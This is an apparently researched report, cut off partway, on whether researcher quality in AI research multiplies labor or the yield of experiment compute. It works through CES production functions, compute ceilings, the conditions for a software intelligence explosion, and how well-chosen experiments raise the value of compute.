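# Whether researcher quality multiplies labor or multiplies the yield of experiment compute

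## How labor and compute combine in AI research

The two main inputs to AI research are cognitive labor, the thinking done by people and, increasingly, AI systems, and experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. Economists and forecasters who study how fast AI could improve relate the two with a production function, a formula that calculates research output from the amounts of labor and compute. The number of researchers and the number of chips have obvious places in this formula, but it is less clear where researcher quality belongs.

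If two labs have the same chips and headcount, the one whose researchers have better judgment should make faster progress. Those researchers choose more promising ideas, drop weak ones sooner and learn more from each trial, a skill that AI researchers call research taste. The formula could represent their better judgment as a multiplier on labor or on the yield of experiment compute.

If researcher quality multiplies labor, a researcher who is q times better counts as q researchers. A lab with better judgment is then like a lab with a larger staff but the same chips, and the staff soon spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. If quality instead multiplies the yield of experiment compute, better judgment makes each unit of compute worth q units, since researchers can learn as much from one well-chosen experiment as from several careless ones. The lab is then like one with more chips,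 which raises the limit that compute places on its progress.

Whether researcher quality multiplies labor or the yield of experiment compute makes little difference when the gap in quality is small. It matters a great deal for forecasts about AI systems that take over research, because researcher quality may then rise many times over while the stock of chips barely changes. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, ask whether being twice as smart is worth as much as having twice as many researchers, and find very little data on the question. If only the total amount of labor counts, then some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers that implausible.

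### What an experiment is, and what else uses compute

An experiment in AI research is usually one or more training runs that test an idea. For example, a researcher who suspects that a different mix of text would produce a better language model trains one model on the old mix and another on the new, keeps everything else the same, and compares their scores. Each run processes a large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, which takes many chips and a lot of time. Theory is rarely strong enough to make the run unnecessary. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. For post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant, the team ran each step several times with different learning rates and other settings, because they could not work out the best settings from existing theory.

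Many experiments use small models and little compute. A near-frontier experiment uses a meaningful fraction, such as 1%, of the compute of the largest training run, and a lab can run only a few of those at once.

Experiment compute is one of three uses of compute that matter for research. Training compute produces the model that a company releases. Inference compute runs finished models, both to serve customers and, now, to run AI systems that work as researchers. Writers who say only "compute" may mean any of the three.

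The final training run is the most visible use of research and development compute, but a fairly small one at the companies with published figures. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, based on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at 9.6% of that figure. Using stock-market filings, they estimate 22.6% for the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% for its competitor Z.ai. The share was also small for the open Olmo 3 series, whose final runs took about 1.49 million GPU-hours, against 6.85 million for development, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

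Work outside the final run includes generating synthetic data and training models that a company never releases, as well as experiments. Denain and Wu point out that spending also overstates how much computation experiments perform, since chips sit idle between runs and when jobs fail. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai. Final training took less than 4% of the project's compute, and failed experiments took 10%. Another 11% went to safety analyses and to ablations, which are runs that remove or alter one component to find out what it contributed.

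Running AI researchers is the newest use of research compute and the hardest to observe from outside the labs. OpenAI reported in its *GPT‑5.6* announcement (2026) that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor by mid-August 2026. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record that same month, although available compute had also grown. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for data on how much labs spend on AI researchers relative to experiments and found none.

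In a production function, compute that runs AI researchers counts as labor because it supplies thinking, as human researchers do. A lab with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between running AI researchers and running experiments, and the simpler models take that division as given. Tadepalli uses "compute" only for the chips that run automated researchers, and so warns that the model does not describe a bottleneck in experiments. In the formulas below, K stands for experiment compute alone.

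### The CES function and its ceiling

The formula at the center of the debate comes from the economics of ordinary production, where L is workers and K is machinery. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, applies it to AI research:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of AI software progress, L is cognitive labor and K is experiment compute. L and K are measured relative to today's levels, so both equal 1 today. Y then also equals 1 today, and its later values are multiples of today's pace. Labor's weight, α, is between 0 and 1. At today's levels, 1% more labor raises Y by α percent, and 1% more compute raises it by 1−α percent.

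The exponent ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, so a lab could make up for any shortage of chips with enough people. At ρ = 0 it becomes Y = L^α · K^(1−α), which economists call Cobb–Douglas, and every doubling of labor multiplies output by the same factor. When ρ is very negative, output depends almost entirely on whichever input is scarcer.

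Economists often express the same property as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how readily a producer can shift from one input to the other. The formula is called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function because σ is the same at every mix of inputs. Labor and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when σ is below 1, or equivalently when ρ is negative. For example, a ρ of −0.4 corresponds to a σ of about 0.71.

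Complements produce a ceiling. Suppose L grows without limit while K stays where it is. With a negative ρ, L^ρ is 1 divided by an ever larger number, so it shrinks toward zero and the labor term drops out of the sum. That leaves ((1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ), which simplifies to

(1−α)^(1/ρ) · K.

This is the compute ceiling, the fastest pace that unlimited labor could reach with fixed compute. With α = 0.5, K = 1 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. The table gives the pace of progress, as a multiple of today's, for several amounts of labor and three values of ρ, with α = 0.5 and unchanged compute.

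| Labor, relative to today | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

With ten times the labor, the three columns are so close that an observer who saw only that much growth would have trouble telling them apart, but they separate as labor grows further. At ρ = −0.4, a thousandfold increase in labor brings the pace of progress most of the way to its limit, and multiplying labor by another thousand increases the pace by less than today's pace.

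The ceiling also depends on the weight α, which gets less attention than ρ. Davidson assumes α is 0.5. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies, and they use a standard result that in competitive markets an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. In the formula above, that would make α about one third. The ceiling would then be 7.6 instead of 32 at ρ = −0.2, and 2.8 at ρ = −0.4.

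The ceiling is proportional to K. Twice the experiment compute means twice the ceiling, whatever the values of α and ρ, while more labor only brings a lab closer to the ceiling it already has. (The formula is symmetric, so unlimited compute with fixed labor would run into a ceiling of its own.)

### Software progress and ideas that get harder to find

The CES function describes research at one moment. A forecast also needs a rule for how progress today affects progress tomorrow. The usual rule adapts a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. Let A stand for the quality of AI software. Cunningham and colleagues define it through the training compute that a given level of capability requires, so that halving the requirement doubles A. By one such yardstick, the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, fell by a factor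 of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The law of motion, in Tadepalli's notation but with Y for research effort, is

dA/dt = δ · Y^λ · A^(1−β).

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and δ is a constant that fixes the units. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. When λ is below 1, doubling research effort yields less than twice the progress because some teams pursue the same ideas. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which happens because each idea works only once and the easy ones are found early. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data scraped off the web and better balancing a model's size with the amount of data it trains on.

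The drag from β can be strong. If β = 1 and research effort stays constant, software improves by the same absolute amount every year. If its quality doubles in the first year, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. Research effort would have to keep growing for the doubling time to stay constant.

Davidson treats Y as the pace of progress, whereas here Y is the effort that goes into it. The two agree at any given level of software when λ = 1. When some work is duplicated (λ < 1), the ceiling on pace is lower than the ceiling on effort. At λ = 0.5, for example, a 32-fold ceiling on effort allows only about a 5.7-fold increase in pace.

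AI systems that can do research close a loop. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suppose that an AI arrives which can fully replace a human researcher and needs c units of compute to run. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, so labor becomes

L = H + A · K_inf / c,

where H is human labor and K_inf is the compute that runs the AI researchers. A rise in A now increases L, which increases research effort, which raises A again. No new hardware is involved.

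A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from this loop, with hardware held fixed. Tadepalli takes "self-sustaining" to require that the growth rate of A keep rising as A rises, which excludes a burst of fast progress that later fades. Davidson uses a more concrete definition, a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) within a year and without more hardware. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues note that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent one even if AI takes over the research.

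Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on a contest between growing research effort and β. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions, which look like this in the notation above:

| Labor and compute | Research effort as A keeps rising | Growth keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (ρ < 0) | levels off at the ceiling | β < 0 |
| Cobb–Douglas (ρ = 0) | grows in proportion to A^α | αλ > β |
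| Substitutes (ρ > 0) | grows in proportion to A | λ > β |

The condition for an explosion is by far the hardest to meet when labor and compute are complements. Once effort has leveled off, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible. Even if ρ is negative, there could be a large temporary speedup while labor climbs toward the ceiling, and its size would depend on how high the ceiling is.

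All three conditions concern how many AI researchers a lab can run. In the equation for L, a copy that chooses better experiments counts the same as any other copy. Whitfill and Wu list uniform labor quality as one of their simplifying assumptions.

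## Three places to put researcher quality in the formula

Let q be the quality of a lab's researchers relative to today's, so q is 1 now and would be 10 if they became ten times better. Let F(L, K) be the CES function of labor L and experiment compute K. The table shows three simple places to put q, what growth economists call each one, and the compute ceiling that results when ρ is negative.

| Reading | Research output | Term in growth economics | Compute ceiling |
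|---|---|---|---|
| Labor reading | F(qL, K) | Harrod-neutral | (1−α)^(1/ρ) · K |
| Compute-yield reading | F(L, qK) | Solow-neutral | q · (1−α)^(1/ρ) · K |
| Neutral multiplier | q · F(L, K) | Hicks-neutral | q · (1−α)^(1/ρ) · K |

Researcher quality, q, makes each researcher count as q researchers in the labor reading and each chip count as q chips in the compute-yield reading. As a neutral multiplier, it multiplies the lab's output by q, whatever the lab's mix of people and chips. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), uses the neutral multiplier.

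The neutral multiplier is the other two readings applied together. The CES function has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. If q multiplies labor and compute alike, it factors out:

F(qL, qK) = (α(qL)^ρ + (1−α)(qK)^ρ)^(1/ρ)
= (q^ρ)^(1/ρ) · (αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)
= q · F(L, K).

The last two rows of the table have the same ceiling because only a multiplier on K can move it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson describes a ceiling that applies to any number of AI researchers, "no matter how smart they are or how quickly they think". This description assumes the labor reading, since smarter researchers would raise the ceiling under the other two.

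Growth economists face the same choice when they decide how technology enters a production function, with capital in place of experiment compute. Acemoglu's (2024) MIT course, *14.452 Economic Growth*, gives the standard definitions. Harrod-neutral progress acts like more labor, Solow-neutral progress acts like more capital, and Hicks-neutral progress multiplies output. After Hicks-neutral progress, any two mixes of labor and capital that produced equal output still do, but both produce more than before.

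Terms like "Harrod-neutral" describe where a multiplier sits in the formula, not what caused the improvement. Groth (2015), in *Skill-biased technical change. Balanced growth theorems*, warns against reading Harrod-neutral progress as progress that comes from labor. Similarly, research taste belongs to researchers, but its main effect could be on how much a lab learns from its chips.

Growth models usually multiply labor by technology, for a reason that does not carry over to AI research. The economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved that steady long-run growth requires progress that acts like more labor. Groth explains that capital accumulates out of output and so tends to keep pace with it, whereas labor grows independently of output. A software intelligence explosion reverses those roles, because the stock of chips stays fixed while better software multiplies the AI workforce.

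Quality could also change the production function itself. Acemoglu notes that technology may alter the entire function, and Davidson argues for a higher ρ in AI research, most likely between −0.2 and 0. One of his several reasons is that economic estimates of ρ capture the effect of more workers but not of smarter ones. With α = 0.5, raising ρ from −0.4 to −0.2 lifts the ceiling from 5.7 to 32, as would a q of 5.7 under the compute-yield reading. But a higher ρ only sets a new fixed ceiling, while under the compute-yield reading the ceiling keeps rising as researchers improve.

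### A tenfold improvement in quality

To see how far apart the readings can be, suppose that α = 0.5, ρ = −0.4 and K = 1, and that q rises from 1 to 10. Davidson takes this value of ρ from an argument by Epoch AI, which borrowed an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing.

At today's level of labor, L = 1, output starts at 1. Under the labor reading, qL is 10, and 10^(−0.4) is about 0.398. Output becomes

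(0.5 × 0.398 + 0.5 × 1)^(−2.5) ≈ 2.45.

If researcher quality multiplies the yield of experiment compute, the 0.398 moves to the compute term. The answer is the same as when quality multiplies labor, because the two terms have equal weights. Treating quality as a neutral multiplier gives 10.

Now suppose that AI researchers have raised labor to 1,000 times today's level. Output is about 4.9 before any gain in quality, close to the ceiling of 5.7. The tenfold improvement in quality raises output to 5.3 under the labor reading, 39 under the compute-yield reading, and 49 under the neutral multiplier. The next table gives the gain from the same improvement at other levels of labor.

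| Labor, relative to today | Labor reading | Compute-yield reading | Neutral multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 8.1-fold | 1.1-fold | 10-fold |
| Same as today | 2.45-fold | 2.45-fold | 10-fold |
| 10 times | 1.6-fold | 4.1-fold | 10-fold |
| 100 times | 1.2-fold | 6.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 1,000 times | 1.1-fold | 8.1-fold | 10-fold |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.01-fold | 9.9-fold | 10-fold |

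The choice between the labor and compute-yield readings matters most when labor is abundant, as in forecasts of automated research. A lab with a thousand times today's labor would gain little from the equivalent of ten thousand times, but it could gain a lot from ten times the chips. As labor grows, the compute-yield reading approaches the neutral multiplier, because the part of q that multiplies labor stops mattering.

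The exact tie between the two readings at today's level of labor depends on the choice of α. With today's inputs and an α of one third, which Ho and Whitfill's guess about research spending would imply, the tenfold improvement produces a 1.75-fold gain under the labor reading and a 3.6-fold gain under the compute-yield reading.

For small improvements, we can estimate the effect of researcher quality on output using the rule that an input's elasticity equals its share of spending. If a lab spends a third of its research budget on labor and the rest on experiment compute, making its researchers 1% better raises output by about 0.33% under the labor reading, 0.67% under the compute-yield reading and 1% under the neutral multiplier.

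### When the ceiling disappears, and when labor sets it

The gap between the readings depends on σ. At σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, q comes out in front of the formula wherever it started:

- labor reading: q^α · L^α · K^(1−α)
- compute-yield reading: q^(1−α) · L^α · K^(1−α)
- neutral multiplier: q · L^α · K^(1−α)

Each version multiplies output by a constant, whatever the amounts of labor and compute. With α = 0.5, a q of 10 applied to either input alone has the same effect as a neutral q of about 3.2. Since researcher quality has no natural unit, no one could tell from data on output and inputs which formula was right. Similarly, Acemoglu treats Cobb–Douglas as an exception to Uzawa's result because progress that multiplies capital can always be rewritten as progress that multiplies labor.

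When σ is above 1, there is no ceiling to raise, and the ranking of the readings reverses. With ρ = 0.5 (σ = 2) and 1,000 times today's labor, the tenfold improvement in quality yields a 9.6-fold gain under the labor reading and only a 1.1-fold gain under the compute-yield reading. Labor can substitute for compute, so a lab with plenty of labor gets most of its output from labor and gains most from improving it.

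The evidence for AI research does not settle whether σ is above or below 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from how four AI companies changed their compute per employee between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they treated compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58. When they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, so they read the result as close to zero, which would make labor and near-frontier experiments almost perfect complements.

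Acemoglu reports in *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change* that most estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution, between labor and capital in the wider economy are well below 1. Davidson reports a range for ρ of −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. Those figures come from industries that may work quite differently from AI research.

The formula's other ceiling, the one that fixed labor sets when σ is below 1, limits the compute-yield reading. However good the researchers become, output cannot exceed

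α^(1/ρ) · L.

A lab with only three researchers would run into this limit even if their judgment were excellent. Each experiment they chose might be worth a hundred ordinary ones, but three people could set up and interpret only a limited number. In the table above, the gain from raising q tenfold under the compute-yield reading shrinks to 1.1-fold when labor is a thousandth of today's.

Tadepalli finds a similar limit in a model where research consists of many tasks and AI can perform only some of them. No matter how many chips run AI researchers, the tasks that only humans can do cap total research at L · h^(−1/(1−σ)), where L is the human workforce and h is the share of such tasks. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, if half the tasks need humans, the cap is about 5.9 times what the humans could do alone. If a tenth do, it is about 370 times.

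With α = 0.5, ρ = −0.4 and today's inputs, even unlimited researcher quality raises output at most 5.7-fold if it multiplies only labor or only the yield of experiment compute. If better researchers produced a tenfold gain at today's inputs, either quality must multiply both inputs to some degree or the assumed ρ is too low.

### Varying researcher quality and compute together

A single comparison between strong and weak researchers cannot show which reading is right. If strong researchers make 2.45 times as much progress at today's inputs, the result fits a q of 10 under either the labor or the compute-yield reading, and a q of 2.45 under the neutral multiplier. The readings differ in how the advantage of better researchers changes with the compute budget. The predictions below were derived from the CES formula for this report and do not come from a published paper.

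Define s as labor's part of the sum inside the formula:

s = αL^ρ / (αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ).

The advantage of better researchers is their output divided by the output of ordinary researchers with the same headcount and compute. Dividing one CES formula by the other gives

- labor reading: (1 − s(1 − q^ρ))^(1/ρ)
- compute-yield reading: (1 − (1−s)(1 − q^ρ))^(1/ρ)
- neutral multiplier: q

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so K^ρ falls and s rises toward 1 as compute grows. Under the labor reading, the advantage grows with the compute budget, from almost nothing up to q, because more compute leaves the lab short of the labor that better researchers supply. Under the compute-yield reading, the advantage shrinks as the budget grows, from q down to almost nothing, because good judgment makes up for scarce compute. Under the neutral multiplier, the advantage stays the same.

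The table below shows how large these differences could be, again with α = 0.5, ρ = −0.4 and today's headcount. Because q is hard to observe, each column uses the value that makes better researchers 38% more productive at today's compute, which is 2 in the first two columns and 1.38 in the last.

| Experiment compute, relative to today | Labor reading | Compute-yield reading | Neutral multiplier |
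|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.20 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Same as today | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 10 times | 1.61 | 1.20 | 1.38 |

A lab could run this test by giving some teams of strong researchers a small compute budget and others a large one, and doing the same with teams of ordinary researchers. Cunningham and colleagues propose a related experiment to measure σ, in which a lab gives its teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute. They note that this would be expensive and that the lab could save money by using AI labor instead of human labor. If the lab also randomly assigned AI models of different ability, the experiment could test the three readings.

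Their cheapest suggestion is to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Those questions cover only quantity. To learn about quality, the surveyors would also need to ask how much more progress managers would make with better researchers at a small compute budget and at a large one.

If σ is above 1, every prediction reverses, so the direction of the result can be misleading. Varying headcount in the same experiment would guard against this. Under the labor reading, better researchers have the same effect as more researchers at every compute budget, whatever σ is. Under the compute-yield reading, they have the same effect as more compute. This comparison would fail only at σ = 1, where the three formulas coincide.

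Quality might also multiply both inputs by different amounts, as in F(q^a · L, q^b · K), where a and b measure how strongly quality acts on each. The labor reading sets a = 1 and b = 0, and the compute-yield reading sets a = 0 and b = 1. With σ below 1, an advantage that grows with compute shows that a is larger than b, but b could still be above zero. The value of b matters for forecasts because the compute ceiling rises in proportion to q^b and does not depend on a. A researcher could estimate b by looking at teams with a great deal of labor and very little compute, where the advantage approaches q^b. Any advantage that remains in that extreme comes from a higher yield on compute.

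### How spending divides between people and compute

The readings also make different predictions about budgets, again from original algebra. Let w be the cost of a researcher and r the cost of a unit of experiment compute. A lab that minimizes cost adjusts its inputs until the last dollar spent on people adds as much output as the last dollar spent on compute. Under the CES formula, the ratio of spending on people to spending on compute is then

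wL / rK = m · (α/(1−α))^σ · (w/r)^(1−σ).

The factor m represents the effect of researcher quality. It equals q^(σ−1) under the labor reading, q^(1−σ) under the compute-yield reading and 1 under the neutral multiplier.

Suppose a lab with a σ of 0.71 splits its budget evenly between people and compute, and its researchers then become ten times better while pay and the price of compute stay the same. The share spent on people falls to 34% under the labor reading, rises to 66% under the compute-yield reading, and stays at 50% under the neutral multiplier. Acemoglu (2017) explains in *Economic Growth Lecture12* that when two inputs are complements, making one more productive raises demand for the other by more than it raises demand for the first. Under the labor reading, better researchers work like a larger staff, so the lab needs more chips to keep them busy. Under the compute-yield reading,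 the lab learns more from each chip, so it needs more people to design and interpret experiments.

In practice better researchers cost more, which makes the predictions harder to test. If pay rises in proportion to q, the labor reading predicts no change in the division of spending, because the lab pays the same price for each unit of effective labor. The neutral multiplier then predicts a larger share for people, and the compute-yield reading a larger share still. The order of the three predictions stays the same, but to test them an observer would need to know how much of the difference in pay reflects quality.

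A published equation already contains a term of this kind. In the version of their model based on near-frontier experiments, Whitfill and Wu define the number of such experiments as

E = x · K / T,

where T is the compute of the training runs for the lab's released models. The factor x captures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large ones. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, x is 1,000. Because x multiplies what a unit of compute yields, it plays the role of q in the compute-yield reading. It also has the predicted effect on budgets: when σ is below 1, a higher x lowers the amount of compute that a lab buys for each employee.

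Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant and note that a constant x doesn't affect their estimate of σ. But if researchers got better at extrapolating during the decade the data cover, the estimate would be too low. For example, a true σ of 0.5 would be estimated as 0 if x had risen in proportion to the cost of labor relative to compute. Improvements in judgment could therefore explain part of their near-zero estimate.

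If researcher quality multiplies labor, rising quality would instead make σ look too high. This bias could hardly explain the other estimate, 2.58. For a true σ of 0.7 to look that high, quality would have to rise about 77-fold every time the cost of labor relative to compute doubled.

Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, used simulated data to find conditions under which economists can estimate both how easily inputs replace each other (σ) and which input technical progress favors. Economists had long struggled to do this, and the received view was that it was impossible. Estimating the production function jointly with the equations for input choices worked better than using a single equation. Whitfill and Wu had only an equation for input choices. Adding the production function would require a measure of each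 lab's research output, as well as its headcount and chips.

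## What makes one experiment worth more than another

Whether researcher quality, q, acts on labor or on the yield of compute depends on what better researchers do differently. The amount a lab learns in a month is the product of experiment throughput (how much experimentation the lab does), exploration quality (how informative those experiments are), and learning per observation (how much general insight the researchers draw from each result).

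A researcher who writes code twice as fast but has no better ideas can raise throughput only while some chips are idle, which fits the labor reading. Better exploration and more learning per observation fit the compute-yield reading, because they increase what the lab gets from chips it was going to use anyway. Research taste covers both of these skills. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, divides it into strategic taste (choosing problems and noticing which anomalies deserve a closer look) and tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting their results). The table breaks these skills into four steps.

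| Step | What a better researcher does | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Works on problems where the answer could change a lot | Raises the value of a result |
| Choosing the experiment | Picks the most promising of many candidates | Raises the value of a result, at some cost in labor |
| Designing the experiment | Gets the same answer from a smaller, shorter or combined run | Saves compute |
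| Reading the result | Draws a more general lesson and spots errors | Raises the value of a result and saves repeat runs |

In the compute-yield formula, saving compute and raising the value of a result both increase q. A researcher who gets the usual answer from half the compute has a q of 2, and so does one who gets twice the usual value from the usual compute. Someone who does any of the four steps in half the time, but no better, supplies more labor without increasing q.

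In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model research in general as a series of stages. Output per scientist is the product of the team's productivity at generating questions and at generating ideas, the chance that a test succeeds, and the number of tests each scientist can run. Doubling the chance of success therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of tests. But if chips limit how many tests the whole team can run, adding scientists doesn't increase total output, while raising the chance of success still increases it proportionally. This is an extreme case of the view that researcher quality multiplies the yield of experiment compute.

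### Questions worth an experiment

A question is worth more when its answer could make a bigger difference. Suppose that loading data takes up 2% of the time in a training run and one central calculation takes up 40%. Doubling the speed of data loading would shorten the run by 1%, while doubling the speed of the calculation would shorten it by 20%. The experiments needed to find each improvement might use the same number of chips.

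An experiment's value also depends on how uncertain its result is. If a change to the training recipe is equally likely to improve efficiency by 2% or reduce it by 2%, adopting it without a test gains nothing on average. With a reliable test, the lab adopts the change only if it helps, for an average gain of 1%. If the researchers are already 95% sure that the change helps, they would adopt it anyway, for an average gain of 1.8%. A test would raise that to 1.9%, so the same experiment is worth a tenth as much.

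Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online discussion of how research taste might improve, includes a proposal to train AI systems to predict experiment results. A lab could then use the predictions to estimate each experiment's value of information, run the experiments that score highest, and skip those whose results are already predictable.

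### The same answer from less compute

The most common way to reduce the compute an experiment needs is to test the idea on a small model first. With models a thousandth of full size, a lab can try 1,000 ideas with the compute of one large run. But some tricks help only small models, and others help only large ones. A good researcher knows which small experiments to trust. Whitfill and Wu capture this skill in their factor x, which measures how far results extrapolate from small runs to large ones.

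Early stopping applies the same idea to time. Suppose a lab looks at each run after a tenth of its planned length and stops the least promising 90%. The average run then uses 19% of the compute of a full one, so the lab can start about five times as many. It will lose some ideas that start slowly and finish well, but fewer if its researchers are good at reading partial results.

Catching bugs before a run also saves compute, but the savings are limited. Failed experiments took up 10% of Moshi's compute, so even if bugs caused all of them, catching those bugs would have freed only enough compute for about 11% more work. Bugs that distort a result without stopping the run can do more damage, because they may lead a lab to drop a good idea or build on a bad one.

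Testing several variables at once can save much more. Suppose a team wants to evaluate seven changes to a training recipe and has enough compute for eight runs. The simplest plan is to run the old recipe once and test each change in its own run, so each estimate is the difference between two noisy runs. A better plan keeps one run with the old recipe and puts four changes into each of the other seven runs, so that every change appears in four runs and every pair of changes appears together in two. To estimate the effect of a change, the team subtracts the average of the four runs without it from the average of the four runs with it, and the effects of the other six cancel out.

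Averaging four runs on each side cuts the variance of every estimate to a quarter. To match this precision by testing one change at a time, the team would have to repeat each run four times, for 32 runs in total. The better design therefore needs only a quarter of the compute, with hardly any extra labor. But it assumes that the effects of the changes add up. If two changes work only in combination, or interfere with each other, the estimates can mislead, so the team has to judge in advance which changes are likely to interact.

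The last step, interpreting the result, adds value after the lab has used the compute. If a change lowers a model's error by 1%, an experienced researcher will ask whether two runs of the old recipe would differ by as much. The researcher might also notice that the model improved only on computer code, not on ordinary prose, which suggests what to try next. Agrawal and colleagues expect this step to need human judgment even in automated laboratories, because someone has to tell a real effect from an artifact of the equipment.

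### Picking the best of many candidates

Economists and forecasters have modeled the choice of experiment more explicitly than any other step. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wrote an early simulation of AI research in which taste is a form of selection. According to *Pseudocode for the model*, the simulation starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has an expected gain in algorithmic efficiency and times for design, programming, running and analysis. The simulation draws these numbers from lognormal distributions, in which a few values are far larger than the rest.

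Ten research teams work through the pool, each running up to three experiments at once. A team of taste T draws T experiments at random and runs the one with the largest gain relative to the serial time it takes. As AI improves, it speeds up every stage except the run. Better monitoring can also shorten the runs, which is the simulation's closest equivalent to early stopping.

Lifland's rule isolates one part of taste, but it simplifies in three ways. Drawing more candidates costs a team nothing. Teams never misjudge which candidate is best. They also favor experiments that are quick, whereas a lab short of chips would favor those that need little compute. (The later AI Futures Model has a single taste multiplier in place of this procedure.)

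To allow for mistakes, suppose that a lab has n candidate experiments, all equally expensive, and can run only one. The true values of the candidates follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The researchers give each candidate a score on the same scale, and the correlation between score and true value is r. If scores and values are jointly normal, a candidate with a score of J has an expected true value of r · J. The lab runs the candidate with the highest score, so its expected gain over a random choice is

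r · M(n),

where M(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the gain, in standard deviations, for several values of r and n.

| Candidates (n) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.26 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 2.31 | 3.47 | 3.85 |

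A lab with poor judgment (r = 0.3) that picks one experiment from 1,000 candidates can expect a gain of about 0.97, close to the 0.92 or so that a lab with good judgment (r = 0.6) can expect when picking one from only 10. In Lifland's simulation, where r is effectively 1 and n is T, either lab would have a taste between 3 and 4 if values were normal.

The labor and compute-yield readings become harder to tell apart here, because coming up with candidates is labor. A lab that hires more people or runs more AI systems to think of ideas raises n, and therefore the value of the experiment it finally runs. An outside observer would see each unit of compute yielding more and might credit better judgment, even though the lab had only added labor.

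To express the gain as a multiplier like q, suppose that the logarithm of an experiment's value is normal, again with a standard deviation of 1. The lab with 1,000 candidates then typically gets e^0.97, or about 2.6, times the value of a randomly chosen experiment, and the lab with 10 candidates gets about 2.5 times. Selection is worth more when candidates differ more, so these figures rise to about 7.0 and 6.3 if the standard deviation is 2.

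Labor is an inefficient substitute for judgment in this example. A lab with an r of 0.3 needs about 570 candidates to match a lab with an r of 0.6 and 10 candidates, and about two million to match it with 100. The weaker lab will also be disappointed more often. The highest-scoring of its 1,000 candidates has an expected score of 3.24 but an expected true value of only 0.97.

AI systems make it practical to generate many candidates. Anthropic has built an automated alignment researcher in which a team of Claude copies works in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings. Adding copies is far easier and cheaper than adding people. But the formula assumes independent candidates, and copies of one model may keep proposing similar ideas, so a thousand proposals might be worth only a few dozen independent ones.

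The same arithmetic applies when the scores come from small proxy experiments. Suppose a lab has enough compute for ten full-size experiments, each of which reveals the true value of one idea. If it tests ten random ideas, the best has an expected value of 1.54. Now suppose it uses the compute for one of those experiments to run 1,000 small ones, each a thousandth of the size, and then tests the nine most promising ideas at full size. The expected value of the best rises to about 2.8 if small and full-size results have a correlation of 0.6, and to about 2.2 if the correlation is 0.3.

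The lab uses the same amount of compute either way, but someone has to think of 1,000 ideas and set up 1,009 experiments instead of ten. Proxies raise the yield of compute only for a lab with enough labor to use them.

### When a few ideas are worth far more than the rest

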